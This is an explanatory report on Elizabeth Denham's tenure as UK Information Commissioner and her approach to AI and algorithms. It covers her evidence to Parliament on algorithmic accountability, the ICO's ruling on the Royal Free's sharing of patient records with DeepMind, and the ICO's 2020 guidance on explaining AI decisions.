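# Elizabeth Denham's record on AI and algorithms as UK Information Commissioner, 2016–2021

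## What could Denham do about AI, and how did she want algorithms held to account?

Elizabeth Denham was the United Kingdom's Information Commissioner from 18 July 2016 to 30 November 2021. The Commissioner heads the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection and freedom of information law independently of ministers. Denham had earlier been Assistant Privacy Commissioner of Canada and Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia. After leaving the ICO, she advised the law firm Baker McKenzie and later chaired Jersey's data protection authority.

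Britain had no AI statute in those years, but it did have data protection law, which covers personal data. Personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, such as a hospital record, a credit score or a face on a security camera. Software that ranks job applicants or turns down loans can hardly work without such information, so the ICO, as the privacy regulator, had a say over AI. It had no say over algorithms that don't use personal data, such as one that forecasts the weather.

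Most legal duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, rather than on the processor, which handles the data on the controller's instructions. The ICO used a housing benefit claim to explain what AI changes in its September 2017 submission to the House of Lords *Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*. Ordinarily, one person works out what information the claim needs, where to get it and how to analyse it, and another handles any dispute. A learning system may choose its own sources and methods. The ICO wrote that the controller's responsibility might stay the same, but that the change affects the requirements for data to be necessary, relevant and fairly used.

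The law's main tool for catching problems early is the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), a written assessment of the risks to people that a controller must make before using their data in a high-risk way. Before 2018 it was called a privacy impact assessment and was good practice but not a general legal requirement.

### The powers, before and after May 2018

For the first 22 months of her term, Denham enforced the Data Protection Act 1998 (DPA 1998), which set out eight principles, including fairness, accuracy and security. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the Data Protection Act 2018 replaced it on 25 May 2018. Britain kept the GDPR after Brexit as the "UK GDPR".

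| Power | Under the 1998 Act | From May 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | £500,000 | About £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Order to stop using data | Yes, by enforcement notice | Yes |
| Compulsory audit | Government departments and NHS bodies; others had to agree | Any controller or processor |
| Demand for information | Refusal was an offence, but no court could force disclosure | A court can order disclosure |
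| Impact assessment | Good practice | Legal duty for high-risk uses |

The fines made the headlines, with a maximum at least 34 times higher than before. For algorithms, the audit power probably mattered more, because a private company could refuse an audit under the 1998 Act. That Act already let the Commissioner order a controller to stop using data, although the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, which held an inquiry into algorithms in 2017 and 2018, listed such orders among the GDPR's new powers in *Algorithms in decision-making* (2018).

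Ministers changed Denham's power to demand information late in the passage of the Data Protection Bill, at her insistence. In March 2018 she complained to Parliament that a magistrate could fine a company for ignoring her demand but could not make it hand anything over, whereas in British Columbia a refusal had been contempt of court. The committee recorded that ministers then amended the bill.

### "Privacy and innovation"

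In her first speech as Commissioner, *Transparency, trust and progressive data protection* (2016), Denham told a business audience in London, "It's not privacy or innovation – it's privacy and innovation". She argued that good data protection benefits businesses that rely on data, because people withhold their data from services they distrust. An ICO survey had found that only one in four UK adults trusted businesses with their personal data, and Denham said she wanted that share to rise by the end of her five-year term.

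The argument is weakest where it assumes that distrust makes people hold back. Plenty of people distrust a service and go on using it, as Denham herself had noticed. The committee quoted her remark that "we become dependent on a service that we can't always extricate ourselves from". Where customers cannot leave, their distrust puts little pressure on the company, and the regulator has to rely on sanctions. Denham did mention "the stick in the cupboard", but in 2016 the maximum fine was £500,000.

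In a speech to the *TechUK Data Ethics Summit* in December 2017, Denham said that the principles of data protection were "fit for purpose" and that people who wanted a new legal framework "miss the mark". She acknowledged that the Data Protection Act 1998 had struggled to keep pace with AI and had not prevented surveillance from becoming the internet's prevailing business model. She looked to the GDPR to address these problems, and said it had been drafted specifically to tackle opaque decisions by machines.

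### The evidence to MPs in January 2018

Denham gave her fullest account of what she wanted from organisations in evidence to the algorithms inquiry on 23 January 2018. Asked what effective accountability looks like, she began with "I think I will know it when I see it", according to the Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018), then gave more specific criteria. She would look for a board that takes part in risk assessments, a senior, independent data protection officer who reports to it, and engineers who can explain what question their system is meant to answer. Her auditors would ask first for the DPIA, and then how the organisation had satisfied itself that its training data (the examples from which a system learns) were fair and representative of the population.

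In its submission to the Lords, the ICO had called this approach "algorithmic accountability". Organisations would have to produce evidence of how they had assessed and audited the effects of the AI they used. In an attached list of steps, the ICO said a controller should ask whether the job needs AI at all, fix the data that go in, limit the system's "self-improvement", and test it on synthetic data where possible. After launch, the controller should audit the system regularly and keep a way for a person to retake a decision.

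Denham wanted different levels of transparency for the public and the regulator. People subject to a significant automated decision should get an explanation and a chance to challenge it. (She told MPs the GDPR gave a right to an explanation in certain cases, which several lawyers disputed.) The regulator should be able to "look under the hood" at the training data and the factors in the program. "Who wants to see code? Who needs to see code?" she asked. The ICO argued in its submission that only a limited number of experts can follow the mathematics, so it was more realistic to tell people about the implications and possible outcomes of an AI system than about the algorithm, and to make up for the missing detail by holding organisations to account before a regulator.

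Neil O'Brien, one of the MPs, asked whether a complainant unhappy with the ICO's answer could take the training data to their own experts. Denham said it depended on the context and on commercial sensitivity, and that the argument for publication was stronger in the public sector. The ICO would have to explain its conclusion well enough to survive judicial review, but would not have to publish all the data. So, at least in the private sector, the complainant would often have to rely on the regulator's inspection.

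Denham told the committee that the ICO had never audited an algorithm, and she spoke of secondments, academic partnerships and help from technology companies as ways to acquire the skill. The office had by then investigated the Royal Free hospital's sharing of patient records with DeepMind, an AI company, but that case was about the records rather than an algorithm. When O'Brien asked whether she was short of powers or resources, she agreed it was resources. Andrew Elliot, the civil servant in charge of the Data Protection Bill, told the same hearing that the government had just given the ICO more freedom over pay to help it attract staff, and that large organisations would pay it higher fees. The ICO had a little under 500 staff in 2016 and more than 800 when Denham left.

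She also wanted systems designed so that someone could audit them. Experts had told her this was necessary because a learning system keeps changing and may pick up a new bias after launch. She said she was not a computer scientist and referred the MPs to the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, for the details.

Other bodies would do much of the routine checking. Under the GDPR, an industry can write a code of conduct, which the data protection regulator must approve, and accredited bodies can certify that an organisation complies. Denham thought financial services might go first. She rejected a single certificate for every field because health, finance and transport differ too much. When the chair, Norman Lamb, asked whether a financial algorithm would need a certificate before use, she corrected him, saying that it "should" get one. Certification was therefore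 voluntary, and the firms with the most to hide had the least reason to apply. The ICO did not approve its first certification schemes until August 2021, three months before Denham left. They covered the disposal of IT equipment, age checks and children's online services.

Denham came closest to calling for a ban when she discussed criminal justice. AI tools could be "part of a decision", she said, but sentencing and parole needed human intervention at the end. She called human involvement a basic requirement of the law, and she hoped to see police tools certified, or at least close work with her office. The bill then before Parliament was less strict. Two months earlier, Silkie Carlo of the campaign group Liberty had warned in the Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2017) that its exemptions could let the police and intelligence services make significant decisions with no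 human check. Louise Amoore, a Durham University geographer who studies algorithms, raised a more practical problem at the same session. She said that in hospitals and at borders, a machine's score makes it harder for a person to decide "against the grain of the algorithm". A parole board could likewise make the formal decision while only following a risk score, and Denham did not tell the MPs how anyone would detect this.

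Denham's boldest statement was a warning to industry about AI systems that nobody can explain. Companies had told her that she might as well give up on neural networks. She replied that where AI uses sensitive personal data to make decisions affecting people's lives, "opaque algorithms are not going to cut it", because they would not comply with data protection law. Read strictly, that would have ruled out much of the machine learning in lending, hiring and medicine. But the GDPR was four months from taking effect, no court had ruled on the point, and Denham left herself room to retreat by saying in the same answer that it might be a question for Parliament. She was also confident that engineers would find ways to explain such systems, and the ICO had begun work with the Turing Institute on how to do it.

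Another limit was that DPIAs need not be public. Denham told MPs she was "not promoting the need to publish" them, because of commercial sensitivity. She seemed to offer review by the ICO instead, saying that organisations building systems on high-risk or sensitive data "have to come to us" with the assessment for comment. That overstated the duty. The GDPR requires a controller to consult the regulator only when the assessment shows a high risk that the controller cannot reduce, so most assessments would reach neither the public nor the ICO. The MPs disagreed with her on publication. In *Algorithms in decision-making*, they asked the ICO to encourage it, in summary form where confidentiality was a problem, and to consider whether the law gave enough power to make controllers improve a poor assessment. Their view seems better, because a summary would have been a small burden on companies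 and would have let journalists and researchers do some of the checking that the ICO had no staff for.

### The argument over an AI regulator

Denham told the committee, "I do not think that we need an AI regulator". She thought a new body would leave organisations unsure whose rulings to follow. She wanted the existing regulators to draw up common principles together and each interpret them for its own sector. The ICO would be "a first among equals" because every sector handles personal data. She wanted the government's planned Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to advise, lead public debate and watch for new problems, but not to make decisions.

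The Oxford Internet Institute, part of Oxford University, had argued the opposite to the same inquiry. It proposed an independent "AI Watchdog" with expertise in law, ethics and computer science, and authority to inspect systems and ensure that automated decisions were fair. Researchers at Oxford and the Turing Institute had made a similar call elsewhere. ITPro reported in *Calls for watchdog to prevent AI discrimination* that they argued companies keep the workings of their algorithms secret, so people who suspect discrimination need a trusted third party to investigate on their behalf.

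Sandra Wachter, a lawyer at the Oxford institute, told the committee of MPs in November 2017 that data protection law applies only to personal data. But a company can train a system on other people's data, or on anonymous data, and then use the resulting profile to judge somebody who was never in the dataset. She said she would be "very hesitant to say" the law was fit for machine learning. A month later Denham told the TechUK conference that the idea that data protection does not work for big data "is wrong".

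Both were partly right. Once a lender applies a profile to a named applicant, the applicant's details and the resulting decision are personal data, and the ICO can act. Its powers are much weaker at the earlier stage, when the model is built from data that identify nobody, and harm to a group with no single identifiable victim may fall outside them entirely. Denham partly acknowledged this. She compared data protection and data ethics to a Venn diagram, and said her remit would not go far enough to answer all the questions society needed answered.

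The two sides were closer on institutions than the word "watchdog" suggests. When an MP asked about auditing, Wachter said that a trusted third party with the power to investigate, such as the ICO, would help where companies feared for their trade secrets. She wanted the code inspected, and Denham said she had the power to inspect it. Denham had good reasons to oppose a new regulator, since sectors do differ and a new body would have competed with the ICO for the same few experts. But her case assumed that the sector regulators would take up the work. The committee accepted the sectoral model and asked the ICO to check that assumption by reviewing how far each main regulator oversaw algorithms, and whether the ICO needed more powers to cover for those that did not see it as a priority. The government's reply was so vague about the ICO's part that Lamb wrote to Denham directly, as Civil Service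 World reported in *Science committee chair seeks clarity on ICO's role in algorithms oversight*.

Later inquiries also disagreed about whether to rely on existing regulators. The Lords Communications Committee found that more than a dozen regulators covered parts of the digital world but none had complete oversight, and it recommended a new Digital Authority, according to UK Parliament's *Lords to debate report on Regulating in a Digital World*. Denham had suggested a milder option to that inquiry, a body to scan the horizon and help with co-ordination, as the peers noted in *Regulating in a digital world*. In 2020 the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the prime minister on ethics, agreed with Denham and told the government that existing regulators should adapt, according to ITPro's *MPs claim AI 'doesn't need' a new regulator*. It also wanted the Centre for Data Ethics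 to have an independent statutory footing and a role in assuring the quality of regulation, Legal Futures reported in *Standards committee backs AI "regulatory assurance body"*. The government created neither the Digital Authority nor a statutory Centre. In July 2020, however, the ICO and the competition and communications regulators began co-ordinating their digital work through a new forum, which is close to what Denham had suggested.

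### Political campaigns and the fine on Facebook

An elections case brought algorithmic targeting to wide notice. In May 2017 Denham began investigating how campaigns, data companies and social media platforms used personal data to target individual voters with messages, chiefly around the 2016 referendum on leaving the EU. In January 2018 she still did not think there was "a huge smoking gun", she told the committee. In March the press reported that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained Facebook data through a personality quiz. About 270,000 people had agreed to take part, but the app also collected their friends' data, reaching at least 87 million people in all. Cambridge Analytica resisted Denham's demand for its records, and she had to get a High Court warrant. In *The GDPR and Beyond*, a speech at the Turing Institute that month, she called the affair "a dramatic case in point"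 of the risk from new technology. In October 2018 the ICO fined Facebook £500,000 for letting an app take people's data without proper consent and for failing to keep the data secure. This was the most the 1998 Act allowed for events that predated the GDPR. Under the GDPR the maximum would have been about $1.6 billion, 4% of Facebook's 2017 revenue. Facebook appealed, then settled a year later and paid without admitting liability. When Denham closed the investigation in October 2020, she reported that Cambridge Analytica had mostly used well-known methods and commonly available technology, and that it had played no part in the referendum campaign beyond some early enquiries involving UK Independence Party data. The fine did not depend on whether the targeting was fair or even worked. The largest algorithm case of Denham's term thus did little to address Amoore's complaint to the MPs that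 the ICO could ask how a company used data but not what form the analysis took.

The affair broadened Denham's view of her job. She later said at the Institute for Government, a think tank, that personal data and its regulation were "indivisible" from debates on AI, Brexit and disinformation, as Hellard reported in *The ICO wants a wider remit where data is used*.

### The speeches of 2021

By 2021 Denham was putting less weight on what the law already settled. At the Oxford Internet Institute on 3 March, in *From facial recognition technology to children online* (2021), she emphasised "knotty questions" and subjective judgments, and said that government, regulators and scientists could not answer societal questions in isolation. In 2018 she had told MPs that she would not start a public dialogue about changing the law, because she was "a creature of statute" and the new ethics centre could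 do it. Now she presented her office's consultation with parents, teachers and children, which had shaped a code on children's data, as the way to decide what is fair. This was consistent with her earlier position, since the code rested on powers Parliament had given her, but she had plainly come to see public consultation as part of a regulator's work.

Denham kept her argument about trust and added examples. She said people had downloaded the health service's contact-tracing app more than 21 million times because they trusted it. San Francisco, she said, had banned police use of facial recognition because people there did not trust it, and so lost whatever benefits it might have brought. The first example is hard to interpret, because fear of the virus would also have led many people to download the app. The second shows that distrust can stop a technology, but not that complying with data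 protection law would have prevented the ban.

Denham's position changed less between 2017 and 2021 than the opposition she faced. In 2017 she was answering critics who thought data protection law too weak for AI, but in autumn 2021 the government proposed to loosen it. The government also floated an idea from a taskforce of Conservative MPs to remove the right to human review of automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. In her foreword to the ICO's *Response to DCMS consultation "Data: a new direction"* (2021), Denham supported the government's review of the law and agreed that the law could be simpler for business. She objected strongly to letting a minister approve the ICO's guidance, because the ICO has to hold ministers to account as well as companies.

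Denham was blunter about human review. Her last formal speech as Commissioner was to BCS, the professional body for computing, on 26 November 2021, four days before she left office. In it she called removing human review "a step backwards", according to the text the ICO released (2021). She argued that if people come to mistrust an algorithm's output, they will stop letting it use their data. She had told MPs in 2018 that human intervention was a basic requirement of the law, and she now asked the government to keep that requirement. Parliament relaxed the restriction on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, but kept a right to ask for human intervention.

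## What did the ICO find about the Royal Free and DeepMind, and was the remedy adequate?

Denham inherited the best-known health data case of her term, which the ICO had opened in May 2016, two months before she took office. The Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, a hospital group, had given the identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients to DeepMind, a British AI company owned by Google. The trust shared them to test Streams, a phone app that alerts doctors and nurses to acute kidney injury. Researchers link this sudden loss of kidney function to about 40,000 deaths a year in the UK.

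### The 2015 agreement

Clinicians at the Royal Free approached DeepMind in July 2015, according to *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms* (2017), the main academic critique of the project. Julia Powles, a legal researcher at Cambridge, wrote it with Hal Hodson, the journalist who had broken the story. At the end of September the trust signed an eight-page agreement with Google UK. The transfer of patient records began on 18 November, though nobody had asked or told the patients. The records included every blood test from the previous five years, all admissions to and discharges from critical care and the emergency department, and diagnoses, some of them unrelated to the kidneys, such as broken bones.

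The agreement allowed Google, through DeepMind, to build far more than a kidney app. It covered tools for diagnosis and decision support "across a range of diagnoses and organ systems", and a service called Patient Rescue that would offer data analysis to NHS hospitals. No clause restricted the use of AI on the records or required them to be kept apart from Google's other data. DeepMind publicly promised never to link the records to Google accounts or products. Powles and Hodson saw no reason to doubt its sincerity, but found little in the contract to hold it to that promise.

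DeepMind announced the project in February 2016 without mentioning how many records it held. *New Scientist* published the details on 29 April. The campaign group medConfidential complained to the regulators in June, according to its *Google DeepMind deal with the Royal Free Hospital broke the law*. In November 2016 the trust and DeepMind replaced the agreement with a much fuller contract, and in January 2017 staff began using Streams to treat patients.

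### A fixed rule, not machine learning

Streams did not use AI. It applied a rule that NHS England had published for all hospitals in June 2014. The rule starts from a blood test for creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. Royal Free London reported that Linklaters, the law firm that later audited the app for the trust, found that it followed "a simple decision tree". Software can learn a decision tree from data, but a working group of kidney specialists and biochemists had agreed on this one. DeepMind's app got the alert and the patient's history to the right clinician's phone quickly.

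The case therefore concerned how an AI company obtained medical records, not biased training data or decisions that nobody can explain. That still matters for AI, because a hospital would also have to test a learning system on realistic data before relying on it. On the day of the ruling, DeepMind's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman and its clinical lead Dominic King wrote in *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned* (2017) that Streams was designed to be ready for "AI-powered clinical alerts".

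### Was testing the app "direct care"?

NHS staff constantly share patients' records without asking them, on the assumption that a patient who seeks treatment agrees to let the people providing it see the relevant information. This is called implied consent, and it covers only direct care, which NHS guidance defines as preventing, investigating or treating illness in "an identified individual". The trust argued that clinicians would use Streams for direct care and that patients had therefore implicitly agreed to the use of their records.

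Dame Fiona Caldicott, the National Data Guardian, rejected this argument. Her role was to advise on the confidentiality of health records, and she had no statutory powers at the time. She wrote to Denham on 12 October 2016 that the trust itself had told her the app was not in use (National Data Guardian, *The Royal Free Hospital's sharing of data with Google DeepMind*, 2016). The trust and DeepMind had only run small tests of a prototype. No clinician had yet used it to care for anyone, so sharing the records was not direct care, and implied consent could not justify it.

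Caldicott also noted that the trust had shared blood test results from GPs, which the published contract did not cover, and that it should have carried out a privacy impact assessment at the start. She proposed asking the trust to consider retrieving the records from DeepMind and suspending the monthly updates until it had resolved these problems.

The trust's medical director, Powis (2016), replied in December that the trust had used patient data only to test Streams, never to develop it. That seems to be true, since the developers had worked with dummy data, according to a law firm's analysis, Hogan Lovells' *Focus on Google DeepMind under the GDPR's Lens*. But Caldicott's objection applied to testing as well, because a patient gets no treatment from an app that clinicians cannot yet rely on. In February 2017 she wrote to the trust that its patients would not reasonably have expected this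 use of their records. Digital Health's *DeepMind Health received NHS data on inappropriate legal basis, says Dame Caldicott* (2017) reported that Sky News obtained the letter in May.

The trust's better argument was about safety. In its *Statement re DeepMind data processing agreement during testing phase Streams app*, it said it had to check that the app showed the right information about real patients, and that "no responsible hospital" would use an untested system. This is a good reason to test on real records, but it does not show that patients had agreed or that the test needed 1.6 million people's records.

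Powles and Hodson also objected that, even after the app launched, DeepMind would not be caring for everyone whose records it held. The trust said that kidney injury affects more than one in six in-patients, so as many as five in six might never need the app. Powles and Hodson admitted that the line was hard to draw, because Streams also monitors people who turn out to be well. But the records included people DeepMind could hardly be caring for, because they had never had the blood test, had left the hospital for good or had died.

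### The ruling of 3 July 2017

Denham largely agreed with Caldicott. She found that the trust had broken four of the eight principles of the 1998 Act. Her letter to the trust explained why, and several law firms summarised her reasons.

Principle 1 requires organisations to use personal data fairly and lawfully. The trust had told patients too little and had no valid legal ground for the transfer, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Significant data breach leads to an undertaking, not a fine* (2017). The ICO rejected the direct care argument. According to Inside Privacy's *UK hospital DeepMind trial failed to comply with UK data protection law*, the ICO said someone who had visited the emergency department in the past five years would not expect a third party to have their record for testing a phone app.

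Principle 3 requires data to be adequate, relevant and not excessive. The trust had not shown that it needed to hand over 1.6 million records for a test. Denham applied "excessive" to the number of people, which Mishcon de Reya found interesting because the Act does not specify whether the word refers to that or to the amount of data about each person. Her reading made the principle more useful against any project that collects a whole population's records without needing them all.

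Principle 6 protects people's rights over their data, including a right to object to some uses. Patients who did not know about the test could not object to it.

Principle 7 covers security and requires a proper contract with any outside processor. The ICO objected that the 2015 agreement did too little to restrict DeepMind to minimal data and a narrow purpose. Denham was also concerned that the trust had assessed the privacy risks only after DeepMind had the data. The ICO did not find that anyone had hacked or leaked the records.

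She asked the trust to sign an undertaking with four terms, set out in the ICO's *Royal Free* (2017):

- establish a proper legal basis for the DeepMind project and any future trials
- explain how it would meet its duty of confidence to patients in future trials
- complete a privacy impact assessment, with specific steps to ensure transparency
- commission an audit of the trial and give the results to Denham, who could publish them

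Denham addressed the rest of the health service in the ICO's *Four lessons NHS Trusts can learn from the Royal Free case*. She repeated her view that hospitals need not choose between privacy and innovation, and said the Royal Free's failings had been avoidable. She advised trusts to assess privacy risks while still planning a project and to "know the law, and follow it". She also said they should not use all the data that cloud computing lets them process, especially in a trial.

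### Why was there no fine?

Denham could have fined the trust up to £500,000. Mishcon de Reya thought that breaches this serious, involving so much sensitive data, might have justified a fine close to the maximum. Charlotte Mullarkey and David Smith, who had been Deputy Information Commissioner until 2015, disagreed in A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data*. To impose a fine, the ICO had to show that the breach was of a kind likely to cause "substantial damage or substantial distress", and they found it hard to see how this one could meet that test.

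Mullarkey and Smith have the better argument. Many patients may have disliked learning that a Google company held their records, but there was no evidence that anyone had misused or leaked them, and "substantial" was a demanding test. A fine would also have moved money from a hospital to the Treasury.

The lack of any binding order is harder to defend. The ICO acknowledged that an undertaking was "not a statutory regulatory power". Denham could instead have issued an enforcement notice, which did not require the same level of harm and was a crime to ignore. She evidently judged that a co-operative trust did not need one.

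There were good reasons to let the app continue. The ICO had investigated the testing in 2015 and 2016, not the live service, which ran under the new contract. By July 2017 clinicians were using Streams for direct care, at least for patients at risk. Nurses said it saved them up to two hours a day, though this figure came from the trust and DeepMind. An order to switch it off because of a fault in how the hospital had tested it might have harmed patients.

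Denham could have let the app continue and still dealt with the surplus records. She had found that the trust had not justified sharing 1.6 million records, and Caldicott had raised the possibility of taking them back. None of the four terms required the trust to delete or retrieve any. The new legal basis and impact assessment might have led it to do so, but a year later medConfidential complained that DeepMind still held data on more than a million past patients whom the app would never help. The remedy probably improved how the trust informed patients and planned trials, but it did much less about the breach of principle 3.

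### Why did DeepMind avoid a finding?

The 1998 Act put its duties on controllers. Denham decided that the Royal Free was the controller and that DeepMind was its processor, acting on the trust's instructions, so only the trust could be in breach. (The GDPR gave processors some direct duties of their own.)

This classification was open to dispute because a party's legal role depends on whether it actually decides how and why to use the data, whatever the contract calls it. Powles and Hodson wrote that DeepMind was arguably a joint controller. The 2015 agreement let it build many kinds of product, and a non-binding memorandum of January 2016 set out plans for a broad partnership in which DeepMind hoped to obtain data for machine learning research. Caldicott had also told Denham that parts of the contract looked like an agreement between two controllers. After the ruling, Powles and Hodson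 objected that the ICO had accepted DeepMind's description of itself without giving evidence for it.

Mullarkey and Smith called DeepMind's involvement "a red herring". They argued that if the hospital had built and tested the app itself, it would still have needed a legal basis and would still have had to inform patients. Their argument is right about principles 1 and 6 but less convincing about principle 7, where the ICO's complaint was about the contract with an outside company. It also doesn't address why the public cared who held the records.

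DeepMind's actual use of the data supports Denham's position more than the contract's terms do. Nobody has shown that DeepMind used the records for anything except Streams. But a broad contract is still evidence about who was in charge, and Denham would have been more persuasive if she had explained publicly why it did not change her mind.

In May 2017 DeepMind's King formally complained about the Powles and Hodson article to the journal that published it, according to *Editorial DeepMind* by the journal's editor, Kun (2018). Seven weeks later Suleyman and King accepted some of the article's criticisms. They said that the first agreement should have been more detailed, that not publicising the work had been a mistake, and that they had thought too little about patients and the public. "We got that wrong," they wrote. The trust accepted all the ICO's findings but maintained that the data had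 always been under its control, according to ICT&health's *UK hospital receives slap on wrist after sharing data with DeepMind* (2017).

### "There is a problem in our law"

In July 2017 Denham told hospitals to know the law and follow it. Six months later, when the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee asked her about moving from research to treatment, she brought up the Royal Free case herself and said, "There is a problem in our law". She said the legal basis for using records in treatment was clear, but a trial needed at least a chance for patients to opt out, unless the hospital used anonymous data or pseudonymous data, in which codes replace names. She suggested that the government's new data ethics centre look into the problem.

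Hogan Lovells had identified the same gap. Neither the 1998 Act nor the GDPR mentions a testing stage. In her letter, Denham had not ruled out testing on personal data, but told the trust to consider the question more fully in its impact assessment. The firm thought the GDPR could make testing harder to justify, because a public hospital could no longer rely on its "legitimate interests" when carrying out its public tasks. It would also struggle to show that patients had consented freely, given its power over them. The hospital might then need a specific law to permit the test.

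The gap partly excuses the trust for relying on the wrong legal basis, but not for its other failures. Without any change in the law, the trust could have put up notices, offered an opt-out, assessed the risks first and used fewer records.

### The audit and the dispute over confidentiality

The trust published Linklaters' audit in June 2018. The audit concluded that the current use of Streams was lawful and that DeepMind used the information only to provide the app. Its recommendations included adding a clause requiring DeepMind to warn the trust if its instructions seemed to break data protection law, and ending the 2016 memorandum (King, 2018, *Royal Free London publishes findings of legal audit in use of Streams*).

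The ICO had asked for an audit of "the trial", but the trust commissioned an audit of its current arrangements. medConfidential was a determined opponent of the project, but it cited passages from the report to show that it excluded a historical review and did not explain why the trust had needed 1.6 million records. The audit therefore did little to settle what had gone wrong in 2015.

Linklaters defended testing in principle, arguing that sharing a record does not breach confidence if it would not trouble the conscience of a reasonable health professional. Denham asked Caldicott for her opinion in August 2018, and Caldicott rejected the argument. Data protection law requires lawful use, so a breach of confidence also breaches data protection law. In *Common law duty of confidentiality*, Denham (2018) said she knew of no guidance for hospitals on how to avoid a breach of confidence when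 introducing technology like Streams.

Caldicott replied that the test should be what patients reasonably expect, not what clinicians find acceptable. She wrote that the audit relied heavily on *Source Informatics*, a case from 2000 that concerned anonymised data and came before the Human Rights Act took effect, and that later judgments had moved towards the patient's expectations (National Data Guardian, 2018). She also repeated that safety testing on 1.6 million identifiable records was not direct care, and doubted whether using so much data was proportionate when the app would benefit relatively few of the patients. She acknowledged that only a court could rule on the point, and that none had done so. But her test fits the purpose of confidentiality better, since a clinician enthusiastic about a new tool is poorly placed to judge whether patients would mind.

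The ICO closed the case in July 2019. According to Royal Free London, the ICO accepted that the trust had completed the undertaking and said there were no outstanding concerns about "the current processing of personal data within Streams". By then DeepMind was handing the app and its team over to Google's health division, and the trust signed new agreements with Google that autumn. Google announced in August 2021 that it would retire Streams.

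### The patients' claim

Andrew Prismall, a Royal Free patient, sued Google and DeepMind in 2022 for misuse of private information on behalf of all 1.6 million people (Claims Journal, 2024). In a representative action like his, one person sues for everybody with the same interest, so the court has to ask whether the claim would succeed for the member of the group with the weakest case, whom UK Human Rights Blog's *Misuse of private information* (2024) calls the "lowest common denominator". That could be someone whose record showed little more than a brief visit for a minor complaint.

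The High Court threw out the claim in 2023, and the Court of Appeal dismissed Prismall's appeal on 11 December 2024 in *Prismall -v- Google UK Limited and another* (2024). Morrison Foerster's *All Class, No Action* explained that not every patient had a realistic prospect of showing that they had a reasonable expectation of privacy in the records, or that the intrusion was more than trivial. The large number of patients, which had counted against the trust in 2017, weakened the claim because a group that size was bound to include weak cases.

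The courts did not decide that the transfer had been lawful. A patient with a sensitive record might have had a stronger case alone, though the damages would probably not have covered the cost of suing Google. The Court of Appeal said a representative claim of this kind would always be "very difficult to bring" (Evans, *Representative actions for mis-use of private information*, 2024). *End of the road for representative information law claims* (2025), by barristers at 5 Essex Chambers, said the judgment had probably ended such claims in information law. For most of the 1.6 million patients, the 2017 undertaking was the only remedy.

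## What did the 2020 AI guidance ask organisations to do?

In March 2017, Denham's office published *Big data, artificial intelligence, machine learning and data protection*, an update of a 2014 report. The ICO recommended that organisations anonymise data where they could, assess privacy risks before they started, and build machine learning systems that an auditor could check for bias and error. The report contained little technical detail on how to do these things. The ICO published two more practical documents in 2020. *Explaining decisions made with AI*, published on 20 May, covers what to tell people when AI helps to make a decision about them, and *Guidance on AI and data protection*, published on 30 July, covers how to keep the system itself within the law.

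Denham wrote the foreword to the 2017 paper and made AI one of the ICO's top three priorities, but specialists did most of the later work. Simon McDougall, who joined in 2018 to run technology policy, oversaw it. Reuben Binns, an AI research fellow at the ICO, led the auditing project, according to the ICO's *Project explAIn Interim report* (2019). The ICO wrote the explanation guidance with the Alan Turing Institute. An independent review of the AI industry had recommended such a framework in 2017, and in 2018 the government asked the two bodies to develop it.

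Neither document is a statutory code. In *About this guidance*, the ICO explains that it uses "must" for legal duties and "should" for good practice. An organisation faces no penalty for ignoring the good practice if it complies with the law in another way.

### When do people want an explanation?

In February 2019 the ICO and a Manchester health research centre commissioned two citizens' juries, in which a small cross-section of the public spends several days hearing experts and reaching conclusions. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports that the organisers chose 36 jurors from 451 applicants, roughly matching England's population in age, gender, ethnicity and education. They also tried to match the jurors' views on automation to a national survey.

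The jurors compared three imaginary systems. System A was 75% accurate and explained its decisions fully, B was 85% accurate with a partial explanation, and C was 95% accurate with none. They voted on which to use in four settings:

| Setting | A: full explanation | B: partial | C: none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching a kidney to a patient | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
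| Choosing offenders for rehabilitation instead of prosecution | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Nearly all the jurors chose to give up an explanation for medical decisions. One group compared a kidney match to winning the lottery, where nobody needs to know the order in which the balls came up. In recruitment and criminal justice, most wanted at least a partial explanation, so that people could challenge a decision, do better next time or check for bias. Only one juror thought AI decisions should come with reasons in situations where a human would not normally give any.

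The juries had to accept a trade-off between accuracy and explainability that may not exist. The ICO acknowledged that some experts consider it artificial, and the organisers picked the accuracy figures to give jurors a clear choice. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that on structured data such as credit records, simple models often do about as well as opaque ones. The votes are good evidence that people's desire for an explanation depends on the setting, but weaker evidence of how much accuracy they would give up to get one.

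The ICO and the Turing Institute then held three roundtables with data scientists, executives and compliance staff. Some executives said organisations blamed technical difficulty when the real obstacle was cost, which supports Denham's confidence that engineers could explain their systems. Others feared that detailed explanations would expose trade secrets or let people game the system. One participant worried that members of the public would exercise their rights more often if they knew more about them.

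### A refused loan, explained six ways

The ICO concluded that no single kind of explanation suits every decision. It listed six in the ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* and divided each into process and outcome. A process-based explanation shows that the organisation designed and ran its system responsibly, while an outcome-based explanation tells a person what happened in their own case. Suppose a woman applies for an £8,000 loan and a model turns her down. The lender could tell her:

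| Type | About the process | About her case |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | How it chose a model whose reasons it can extract | Two missed payments and a nearly full credit card put her above the risk limit |
| Responsibility | Who built the model and who manages it | Whom to contact for a human review, and how long it takes |
| Data | Where the training data came from and how staff checked them | Which entries in her credit file it used |
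| Fairness | How it tested the model for bias | Whether it treated similar applicants the same way |
| Safety and performance | How it measures and monitors errors | How reliable the prediction is for someone like her |
| Impact | How it weighed the harm that wrong refusals do | What the refusal could mean for her later applications |

If the rationale is right, she can pay down the card and apply again. If the data explanation shows that one of the missed payments was somebody else's, she has grounds to challenge the decision.

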